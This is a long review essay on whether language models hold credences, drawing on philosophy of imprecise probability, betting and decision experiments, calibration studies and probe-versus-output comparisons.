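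Dragonevskiy shows that the norms of text prediction and coherent belief can conflict even when each author is consistent. Suppose half of all authors think that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and half think it doesn't, and that 80% of the believers write informally while 80% of the others write formally. A perfect predictor of text gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after an informal question and 0.2 after a formal one. Suppose these probabilities set the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. A trader could buy the ticket at 0.2, sell it at 0.8 and keep 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because these are already the correct predictions of what authors write.

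But if the style of the question stays the same, the perfect predictor is coherent, because an average of coherent credences is coherent. After an informal question, for example, it gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.2. Disagreement between authors can therefore explain why a probability changes with the style of the question, but not why Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation when the questions differed only by the word "not". That must have another cause, such as imperfect learning or training text whose authors contradicted themselves.

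## Is there a credence if the number changes with the prompt?

Suppose someone asks a model in ten different ways whether a bill will pass this year, and its stated probabilities range from 0.55 to 0.80. The model might have one credence that it reports unreliably, several credences, or none. We can't determine which from the range alone, partly because some changes to a prompt give the model a good reason to change its answer.

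### Harmless changes and evidence

Reordering the options or replacing "How sure are you?" with "How confident are you?" gives a model no information about the bill. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, requires that rational credence not depend on irrelevant differences in presentation. A user who insists that the bill will fail is a harder case, because her opinion is evidence if she knows something about the bill.

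Stated confidence often stays nearly the same when the prompt is reworded without a change in meaning. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models ten versions of the instruction to answer a question, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". On two of their datasets, when the answer stayed the same, stated confidence had an average standard deviation of only one or two percentage points. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the scores from two equivalent requests for confidence, compared with the 0.63 that Kumaran and colleagues found for Gemma.

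Steady confidence isn't by itself good evidence of a credence, since a model that wrote "90%" after every answer would be steady too. Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence also hardly changed when a model gave an answer with a different meaning.

Framing can have a larger effect. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gives seven models the same probabilities, framed as gains or losses. The kind of recommendation changed in about 37% of matched cases, more than variation between repeated runs could explain. But the prompts supplied the probabilities, so the framing may have changed how the models valued the outcomes rather than how likely they took them to be.

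*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how evidence changes the probabilities that models give. If the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make that less likely. Jhang asked for probabilities before and after adding one such sentence, in separate sessions. Across 15 setups, the probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller when the sentence began "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". This difference isn't a sign of instability, because it is reasonable to give hearsay less weight. But asking for five weighted estimates instead of one, which adds no evidence about whether it rained, reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale by 7 to 39 points.

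Models don't always respond sensibly to evidence either. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models received evidence of increasing strength for or against a claim, and their probabilities reversed direction in 27% to 47% of cases. The same models committed the conjunction fallacy in only 0% to 10% of cases.

### Five readings

We can interpret the variation in at least five ways, which predict different data.

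| Reading | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| One credence, reported with noise | Answers scatter around a stable value, which predicts the answers to new prompts |
| Different credences in different conversations | Answers agree within a conversation more than between conversations |
| A credence formed only when someone asks | Nothing in the model predicts the number before the question, and the form of the question affects it |
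| One imprecise credence | Within one conversation, the model declines both sides of a bet over a range of odds |
| No fact of the matter | Different methods give stable but conflicting numbers, and none of them predicts the rest |

Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence that a model's varying answers are noisy reports of a single credence. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They assumed that a single hidden number lay behind all 16 answers, inferred it from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and assuming two hidden numbers did not detectably improve them. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, so it is more tempting to say that those models have no definite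 credence.

The same study also supports the view that a model can have different credences in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. These results are compatible. The credences are similar because every conversation starts from the same training, but if credences belong to instances, a model that reasons its way to 0.55 in one conversation and 0.80 in another may have a different credence in each.

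The evidence is mixed on whether credences form only when someone asks. Kumaran and colleagues found a signal in Gemma that was present before the request for confidence and affected the confidence it stated. But *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that asking for confidence alongside each answer made models easier to talk out of their answers in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The request apparently changed the state it was supposed to measure. The stated confidence still carried some information, because it fell gradually before a model gave in, and models with low initial confidence gave in more easily.

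Shared mechanisms are weaker evidence for a single credence. *Wired for Overconfidence* found that three or four of the five components that contributed most to inflated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B were the same when the confidence question was reworded. A shared mechanism could equally be passing on the same bias each time as the same credence.

### Imprecise credence

Philosophers represent an imprecise credence by a set of probability functions, each of which gives every proposition a precise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, where each function represents one member's opinions. If the members' probabilities for the bill run from 0.55 to 0.80, the credence in the bill is [0.55, 0.80]. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

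One reason to allow imprecise credences is that evidence can be sparse. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks that precise credences would be the wrong response to such unspecific evidence, even for someone with unlimited ability to calculate. Another reason is that evidence can conflict. If one witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one says that it favours tails, a credence of exactly 0.5 doesn't show that they disagree.

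Isaac Levi distinguished credences that are indeterminate in this way from precise credences that we measure badly, so a range of 0.55 to 0.80 across prompts doesn't by itself amount to an imprecise credence of [0.55, 0.80]. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the bill passes, and the model can buy or sell it for 70 cents. If the model has a credence of 0.55 in one conversation and 0.80 in another, it should sell in the first and buy in the second. If it has an imprecise credence of [0.55, 0.80], it has the same attitude in both conversations. On a cautious rule, it buys only below 55 cents and sells only above 80, so at 70 cents it does neither. It still wouldn't buy if the price dropped to 69 cents, although someone whose credence was exactly 0.70 would.

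An imprecise credence might also produce no variation at all. A model that has to give a single number could write "0.7" every time.

Refusing both sides of a bet could mean that a model avoids bets in general, so a researcher would need a comparison with known odds. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which provides one, contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue explains both choices, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3. A set of probabilities from 0 to 2/3 can explain them. Ellsberg's urn appears in models' training data, however, so the test would need unfamiliar examples.

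### Dilation and Elga's bets

If credences can be imprecise, new evidence can make them less precise, which is called dilation. In an example from Roger White, you have no idea whether a proposition X is true, so your credence in it is [0, 1]. Someone who knows the answer writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. She hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up. Your credence in heads was 0.5, but you now know that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so your credence in heads becomes [0, 1]. The same would have happened if "not X" had landed facing up. It seems absurd that you can know in advance that looking at the coin will make your credence in heads so much less precise.

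Defenders reply that every committee member updates sensibly. A member who gives X a probability of 0.9 moves to 0.9 for heads if "X" is up and to 0.1 if "not X" is up, and these two values average 0.5. The committee's two possible results have the same range but are different sets. A range therefore doesn't fully describe an imprecise credence, and the lowest and highest answers from ten prompts describe it even less fully.

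Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. We can adapt his bets to the bill. Someone offers to sell you the ticket for 65 cents and then, whatever you decide, offers to buy a ticket of the same kind from you for 70 cents. If you accept both offers, you make 5 cents whether or not the bill passes, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Anyone with a precise credence accepts at least one, because every number is either above 0.65 or below 0.70. But if your credence is [0.55, 0.80], the expected profit on each offer ranges from −10 to 15 cents, and a permissive rule lets you refuse both. We could require you to bet as if your credence were the midpoint, 0.675, but then the imprecision would make no difference to what you do.

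Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others reply that Elga overlooked some decision rules. One is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected profit is highest. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains how this works when you know both offers are coming. If you have bought the ticket, selling one guarantees 5 cents, while not selling has a lowest expected profit of −10 cents, so you will sell. If you haven't bought it, selling has a lowest expected profit of −10 cents, while refusing guarantees 0, so you will refuse. Your choice about the first offer is therefore between 5 cents and nothing, and you should buy. Mahtani objects that people with imprecise credences bet unpredictably, so they can't count on their own later choices.

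Even if Elga is right, a language model could have imprecise credences, because his conclusion is about perfect rationality. But anyone who attributes imprecise credences to a model still needs to answer his question about how they guide choices.

### Weight of evidence

A single number also leaves out how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose you start with no idea how a coin is biased. After seeing k heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule (with every bias equally likely at the start) gives the next toss a probability of heads of

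p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

With a uniform prior over a coin's bias, the credence that the next toss will land heads is 0.5 before any tosses and still 0.5 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. One more head raises it to 0.67 in the first case but only to 0.5005 in the second. The two credences are equal, but the second is much more resilient, meaning that new evidence changes it less. Advocates of imprecise credences might instead represent the untested coin by the interval [0, 1] and the well-tested one by 0.5. However, an imprecise credence can widen as evidence accumulates, which is called dilation, so its width isn't a reliable measure of the weight of evidence.

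A credence of 0.6 based on a thousand coin tosses may be harder to change than a credence of 0.9 based on a rumour. This complicates Hofweber and colleagues' suggestion that stronger beliefs should be harder to give up.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured the weight of beliefs in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They described up to 64 coin tosses either as a record, which listed every outcome, or as a summary, which stated only the number of heads and tails. Then they added 16 new tosses and asked for an estimate. If a is the effect of the old proportion of heads on the final estimate and S is the effect of the new proportion, the weight of the old belief is

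w = 16 × a/S

For an ideal observer of 64 tosses, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, so the weight w is 64. The results for three of the models show how much the weight depended on the form of the evidence and on the question.

| Model | Expected heads in 100 tosses: record | Expected heads in 100 tosses: summary | Chance of heads on next toss: record | Chance of heads on next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
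| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

These differences change how far new evidence should move an estimate. If an observer starts at 0.5 and then sees 12 heads in 16 new tosses, the estimate should rise to 0.55 when the starting estimate has the weight of 64 tosses, to about 0.65 when it has the weight of 9, and to 0.52 when it has the weight of 151. Across all nine models, 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary, and larger models came no closer to 64.

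Li and colleagues conclude that these models hold an answer but not the evidence behind it, and reread the text to work out the answer's weight. When they kept later parts of Llama-3.1-8B's computation from using the first 48 tosses of a record, the belief lost about 70% of its weight. They also changed the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models to install the answer that a record would have produced. Sixteen new tosses removed most of this change, while an irrelevant passage of the same length left it in place. When three models wrote out the counts while reasoning, 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 in either form, close to the correct value.

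This favours the view that part of a credence forms only when someone asks, at least for beliefs based on the prompt. A belief about Australia's capital may work differently, because the model learned it in training and has no text in the prompt to reread.

### Credal language models

Some researchers deliberately design systems to give a range of probabilities. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) add several adapters (small sets of extra trained weights) to one model. They train the adapters with different settings and samples of the data, so the model's probabilities differ somewhat depending on the adapter. The lowest and highest probabilities for an answer become its lower and upper probabilities.

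The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. If Canberra's probability ranges from 0.45 to 0.80 and Sydney's from 0.10 to 0.50, the system lists both. On multiple-choice tests with three models, it gave a single answer to 73% to 91% of questions and was right on 89% to 98% of those. When the researchers corrupted the text supplied with the questions, the share given a single answer fell from 87% to 92% down to 65% to 71%.

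This output is useful to users, but it doesn't describe an attitude of the original model. The range comes from disagreement between adapters that the researchers added. Each adapter has precise probabilities, and adding another can only widen the range. We could perhaps attribute an imprecise credence to the whole system, since the range determines whether it commits. Manchingal and colleagues also mention Yang and colleagues, who prompt a model to state lower and upper probabilities itself. An answer like "between 55% and 80%" would be closer to a report of an imprecise credence, but the model would also have to choose as if it had one.

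## Do models act on the probabilities they give?

Someone who says there is a 90% chance of rain but leaves her umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, or she may not believe what she said. The same two explanations are possible when a language model states a probability and then makes a decision that doesn't fit it.

### Inferring a credence from a choice

Suppose a bet gains r points if a patient has kidney disease and loses one point if she doesn't. Someone whose credence that she has it is p expects to gain

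rp − (1 − p) = (r + 1)p − 1

which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). The threshold is 33.3% at r = 2 and 20% at r = 4. If a model accepts the bet at r = 4 but declines it at r = 2, its credence should be between 20% and 33.3%.

This inference assumes that the model wants points, and that losing one matters to it exactly as much as gaining one. If a loss matters twice as much, a model with a credence of 0.4 accepts only when 0.4r is more than 2 × 0.6, so r must be above 3. A model with a credence of 0.25 that treats gains and losses equally also accepts only when r is above 3, so we can't distinguish the two models by offering them bets on the patient being ill.

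Bets on the patient being healthy can distinguish the two models, because the first accepts them when r is above 1.33 and the second when r is above 0.33. But this test fails if a point is worth more to the model when the patient is ill than when she is healthy, because that preference affects every bet in the same way as a higher credence that she is ill.

We also don't know whether a model cares about money, as Herrmann and Levinstein warned. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. In half the runs, the predictors also received a million units of an invented currency and staked between 1 and 100,000 of them on each prediction, at even odds. Their predictions were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

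The size of the stakes was more informative. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, while those with the largest stakes were right 99% of the time (168 of 170). So a model told to maximise an imaginary balance can make choices that vary sensibly with how likely it is to be right. But a stake may be just another way of writing down confidence, so the result doesn't show that the models wanted coins.

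### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal and colleagues compared confidence with action in seven models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They began by giving each model $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that put the probability of heads at 0.25. Heads was underpriced, so the models should bet on it. A model told to maximise its expected money should bet everything, and one told to maximise the expected logarithm of its money should bet about $33. Six of the seven models always chose the right side, including when the market overpriced heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amounts.

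The models did much worse when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. Pal and colleagues took questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence from its stated probability and from its output probabilities for "T" and "F". Then they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model whose probability for the event is 0.7 should bet against it when the market's probability is 0.8, even though the event is likely by either estimate.

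No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm, most models would have come closer to the best bets by not betting at all. Their bets weren't random, however, because the side each model chose under one goal correlated at about 0.9 with the side it chose under the other.

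A model might reasonably revise its probability on seeing the market's, which is itself evidence. But a partial revision wouldn't change which side the model should bet on. A model that started at 0.7 and moved part of the way towards a market probability of 0.4 might end up at 0.5, which is still above the market's, so it should still bet on the event. Only a model that fully adopted the market's probability would have no reason to prefer either side.

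In the second experiment, the models answered trivia questions, and in a separate conversation they could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues tested whether models searched less often as their confidence rose, without assuming a threshold for being unsure. They used a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect consistency. The correlations were mostly positive but moderate, and close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's output probabilities.

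The third experiment tested whether models kept their confident answers when a user said those answers were wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models. This is a less direct test of credence than the bets, because a model can be confident of a belief and still give it up easily if there is little evidence behind it.

Good calibration barely predicted consistency. The correlation between the two averaged 0.17 across the experiments, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. These figures are rough because they come from only seven models, but a model can evidently give accurate probabilities without acting on them.

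Pal and colleagues suggest that the measurements may miss the confidence that guides a model's choices, or that the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. They think both explanations are partly right. Consistency under challenge improved when they told the open models to add a percentage to each answer, perhaps because the percentage was then part of the input for the next reply.

### Decisions about patients

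A mistaken bet doesn't necessarily show that the stated probability is insincere, so Yamin and colleagues used a less demanding test. They checked whether a roughly rational agent with some set of utilities could hold the stated probability as its credence and still make the model's decisions. The agent could choose somewhat randomly, but its utilities could depend only on its action and on whether the patient was ill. If utilities could also depend on the patient's other details, they could explain any pattern of decisions.

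Their first test is whether decisions contain information about the outcome that the stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 30% is its credence for each patient and only chance determines which ones it diagnoses, those 40 should be ill about as often as the other 60. If 18 of the 40 are ill but only 12 of the 60, the decisions reflect information missing from the stated probability. This is so even though the 30% is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill.

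The second test is whether choices shift steadily with the stated probability. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Let q_a(p) be the share of cases with stated probability p in which it takes action a, and d_a how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if she is healthy. Then

Σ q_a(p) d_a, summed over the actions

should never fall as p rises. Yamin and colleagues don't assume any values for d_a. A model fails only if no values, apart from giving every action the same one, would make its choices fit.

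One study tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one with high and one with minimal reasoning, on 200 cases in each of four medical settings. It collected the models' probabilities and decisions in separate conversations.

| Setting | Average reduction in error when the decision is added to the stated probability | Models whose choices clearly shifted steadily |
|---|---|---|
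| Heart disease | 16% | 3 of 4 |
| Crying children | 5% | 4 of 4 |
| Children with fever | 2% | 2 of 4 |
| Diabetes | 8% | 0 of 4 |

The error is the squared error in predicting whether the patient was ill. All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test, but the amount of missing information was often small. Llama accounted for nearly all of the 8% for diabetes. It averaged 15% across settings, compared with 5% or 6% for each of the other models. On the second test, only Llama's choices about fever were a clear violation. For six combinations, including all four for diabetes, the results were compatible with choices that didn't always shift as the probability rose.

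Small failures on the first test don't show that a model lacks credences. A model might have a credence of 0.27 that one patient is ill and 0.33 that another is, write "30%" for both, and still treat them differently. Its reasoning may also have led it to 0.25 when it stated a probability and to 0.40 when it made a decision.

Passing the tests would not prove that a model had the credence it reported either. A model that stated random numbers and made random decisions would pass the first test, and one that lied skilfully enough could pass both. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to "failing to falsify" a report than to proving it.

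### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for noise of this kind, since they treat all 16 of a model's answers about a case as imperfect signs of one hidden number. If z is that number, they assume that a model's probability P of saying yes to prompt j follows

log(P/(1 − P)) = αⱼ + βⱼ log(z/(1 − z))

where αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the prompt and βⱼ is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The stated probability is z plus noise, which gives z its scale.

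The nine models in the study judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which condition in a social-science experiment would have the higher average outcome. Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely the event was, and one asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 set four thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, for example, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability was at least 20%, another offered a bet that would gain four points or lose one, and a third said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

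For the most capable models, the hidden number explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers it predicted. It still predicted answers well when Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two of the three ways of setting thresholds, or two of the three subjects, and tested it on the remaining one. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted over 90% as well, relative to chance, as all the other answers together.

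Weaker models made different decisions when given equivalent prompts, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the matching instruction. This could be incoherent, but a person who disliked gambling would do the same. The strongest models showed little of this effect, and their decisions changed close to the thresholds in the prompts.

When a model's reasoning raises the probability it states, its decisions tend to change to match. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write 20 pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject, then predicted the models' decisions from their stated probabilities and the reverse. About half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case came from differences in its reasoning, and its decisions depended on that reasoning too. Predictions were better, sometimes much better, when the probability and the decision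 followed the same reasoning, although answers that followed different reasoning usually still helped. We can't tell from this whether the two agree because of a state inside the model or because both follow the same written reasoning, such as a statement that a patient's age is a serious concern.

### Why the results differ

The results of the betting study and the latent-variable study differ partly because they tested different models. Pal and colleagues' models date from 2024 and 2025, while Smolin and Wilder's strongest results include those for GPT-5.6 Terra. The weaker models Smolin and Wilder tested were inconsistent too. But the choice of models can't fully explain the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the coin toss perfectly and still did badly on the real bets.

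The Metaculus bets were also harder. To choose a side, a model has to compare its own probability with the market's, and the two may be close. If its probability is 0.62 and the market's is 0.58, a little noise can reverse its choice. Smolin and Wilder's cases included patients and players with very different risks, and even a noisy model can easily rank a patient at 60% above one at 2%. Smolin and Wilder also had the models reason before every answer, while Pal and colleagues' measure based on output probabilities used a single-letter reply.

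Finally, the studies use different standards. Suppose the odds make a bet worth taking when the probability of winning is above 33.3%, but a model accepts only when its stated probability is above 50%. Its choices would often be wrong by Pal and colleagues' standard, but Smolin and Wilder's formula could predict them perfectly by assigning that prompt a high threshold. Being able to adjust the threshold matters most for the weaker models. For the strongest, Smolin and Wilder also made good predictions using the thresholds stated in the prompts, with only a general correction applied to all of them.

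The results are therefore compatible with a model having a degree of belief that it reports and acts on imperfectly. They fit this view best for recent models making simple decisions, and much less well for older models betting against a market.

### When failure is costly

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models contracts to write Python functions. Success earned a dollar and failure cost a dollar, so a model maximizing expected profit should have accepted whenever it estimated its chance of success at more than 50%. Each model received 512 sequences of nine contracts, half of which it could fulfil, and had access to the results of its earlier attempts.

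Every model remained overconfident, even after failing repeatedly. But their decisions nearly always followed a threshold on their stated chance of success, which Barkan and colleagues allowed to depend on how much money the model had made so far. At the threshold a rational agent is indifferent, so if w is its profit so far and t its threshold,

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

This lets us work out the utility u of each amount of money. Suppose a model with no profit accepts a contract only if the chance of success is at least 70%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) is about −2.3, so losing a dollar is about 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models were averse to risk in this way. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its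 acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit.

The models seem to have made reasonable choices based on overconfident credences, but the format made it easy for their decisions to match their stated likelihoods. They wrote the likelihood and then the decision in a single reply, so the likelihood was already in the text when they decided. Fitting a threshold is also a weak test of a model that accepts nearly everything, because a very low threshold predicts almost all its decisions.

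In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found far less agreement between models' stated confidence and their choices when they varied the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% at penalties of 10 or more. At that confidence, answering with a penalty of 10 has an expected score of about −2.6, yet the model's choices matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. The other nine models ranged from 12% to 62%.

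The models kept answering even when Wang and colleagues told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. All ten would have scored better if a simple program had used their stated confidence to decide for them. The stated confidence may play little part in the choice, or training may have given the models a strong tendency to answer, which the threat of losing imaginary points does not overcome. In Ramsey's terms, the second explanation concerns desire rather than belief, and we can't tell from the models' answers alone which explanation is right.

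Even a close match between confidence and action might not show that the confidence is a credence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". For four models without reasoning, ratings on a ten-level scale predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Output probabilities mostly predicted the decision and correctness about equally well. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence shared with output probability, the remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness.

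Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence is mainly a sign of readiness to commit to an answer, not an estimate of whether the answer is right. But an inaccurate credence would also predict commitment better than correctness. For example, we say a gambler is confident in a bad system even though his confidence predicts his bets much better than it predicts the results.

Changing the stakes could distinguish the two interpretations, because a higher penalty should make someone less willing to commit to an answer but no less confident that it is true. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly changed as penalties rose, as a credence should. However, the models' decisions hardly changed either, so the result doesn't show that this confidence guided them. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study came closer to acting on a credence, since their choices changed with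 the odds in ways that a single hidden number could predict.

### From "as if" to credences

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) also proposes a way to test for credences and utilities together without asking for a probability. The model repeatedly divides a budget between tickets that pay out in different circumstances, at prices that change each time. Suppose it buys more rain tickets than dry-weather tickets when they cost the same. If rain tickets then become cheaper and it buys more dry-weather tickets than rain tickets, no fixed credence in rain can explain both choices, as long as each extra dollar is worth no more to the model than the last and money is worth the same in any weather.

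The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a general version of this. A finite set of such choices satisfies their condition exactly when one set of credences and one utility function of this kind can explain all of them. A researcher could check this condition on a list of a model's actual choices, whereas Savage's theorem requires preferences among every possible act. Andrews reports that nobody appears to have run this check on a language model. He also warns that a model could pass with absurd credences and terrible goals, since the condition requires only that they fit together.

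Smolin and Wilder cite the interpretationist view, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On that view, and on a behaviourist one, a model that acted as if it had credences would have them. The obvious objection is that a short program with a formula for kidney risk could answer all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts about patients perfectly, and few people would say that it believes anything about the patients.

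An interpretationist can reply that the program does only one thing. A language model answers questions about patients, werewolves and experiments, and its choices in two of these areas help researchers predict its choices in the third. This seems a good reason to treat the model differently from the program, but it makes having credences a matter of degree, with no clear threshold for how good the predictions must be. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

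Mentalists want to know what produces the pattern. The hidden number z comes from Smolin and Wilder's statistics, and their experiments don't locate it inside a model. Sixteen doctors from the same medical school would probably give similar answers about a patient without sharing any mental state, because they all learned to look for the same signs. A model might likewise assess the patient afresh for each prompt. A mentalist could still count each assessment as a brief credence, but would need evidence that the model's choice depends on it.

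The best evidence of that kind comes from altering activations. Kumaran and colleagues raised and lowered Gemma's rate of declining to answer by steering its activations, which suggests that an internal state affects the choice. They also told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, and report that the models used their confidence to do this at different thresholds. Kumaran later found that Gemma 4's activations just after an answer predicted whether it would commit to that answer, and that steering them along a direction associated with stated confidence changed the decision.

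Steering may still change a model's willingness to answer rather than its credence, but offering it bets for and against the same claim could distinguish the two. Suppose an intervention lowers a risk-neutral model's credence that a patient is ill from 0.4 to 0.3. The model should stop accepting a bet that gains two points if she is ill and loses one if she is healthy, but keep accepting one that gains four points or loses one. It should also start accepting a bet that gains half a point if she is healthy and loses one if she is ill, since that bet is worth taking only when the credence that she is healthy is above two thirds. A general reluctance to commit would instead make the model turn down more bets on both sides.

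## Which signal counts when they disagree?

In the Canberra example, the output probability is 0.72, the model names Canberra in 78 of 100 runs, it states 95% confidence, and the probe reads 0.85. The gaps are often much larger in real models. Before choosing one number as the credence, we should check whether the numbers conflict, since they may measure different things.

### How far the signals disagree

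*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) compared the output probabilities of six models with the certainty they expressed in words. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.4 for GPT-4 and about zero for the original GPT-3. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found correlations of 0.13 to 0.38 across individual questions. After sorting the questions into ten groups by output probability, the paper found a correlation between the group averages of 0.75 or higher in six of eight cases. So the two signals mostly gave similar rankings of how hard the groups of questions were, but on a single question one signal was a poor predictor of the other.

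The gap persists in later work. Across the Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, the correlation between stated confidence and probe readings was only 0.09. Rescaling the signals separately for each model and dataset raised the correlation to 0.83, but mostly because both signals then reflected how hard each dataset was.

Probes and output probabilities can also favour opposite answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe of its activations favours "no". Some researchers had taken such cases as signs that models lie. Liu and colleagues examined two early models on three sets of questions and found that in most disagreements the probe or the output probability favoured its answer only slightly. Confident contradictions were common on only one set,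 where the probes also made many mistakes. A weighted average of the two signals beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the output probabilities contained some information that the probes missed.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors to make the signals disagree. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made 900 more versions in which one of the model's earlier answers contained a wrong value, such as a number ten times too large. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. A linear probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, and above 0.91 for types of error it wasn't trained on. But without extended reasoning, the models never hedged. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the scores clustered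 at the two ends of the scale, and answers were wrong about equally often at both ends.

The same probe did no better than chance at predicting which planted errors would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This result probably rests on few cases, because the models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems and the errors lowered this by only a few points. The probe detected whether the text contained a mistake, while the confidence score was about whether the final answer was right, so the model didn't have two credences in one proposition. It still went wrong, because it should have used the information about the mistake to lower its confidence in the answer.

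### The signal that guides choices

If a model bets on Canberra as someone 80% sure would, we have good reason to say its credence is 0.80, even if it states a different confidence. This rule fits Ramsey's account, and mentalists can accept it if an internal state causes the bets.

More than one signal can pass the test. Kumaran and colleagues found that output probability and stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, yet each improved predictions of when a model would decline to answer, even after they controlled for the other. Different choices may also correlate with different signals. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) measured how far models shifted their views on health claims when they saw contrary evidence. The size of the shift correlated with the gap between stated confidence and the certainty of the output probabilities in Qwen3.5-9B, but with how much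 the spread of the output probabilities changed in Llama 3.3 70B. Both correlations were below 0.2, so neither signal explains much of the behaviour.

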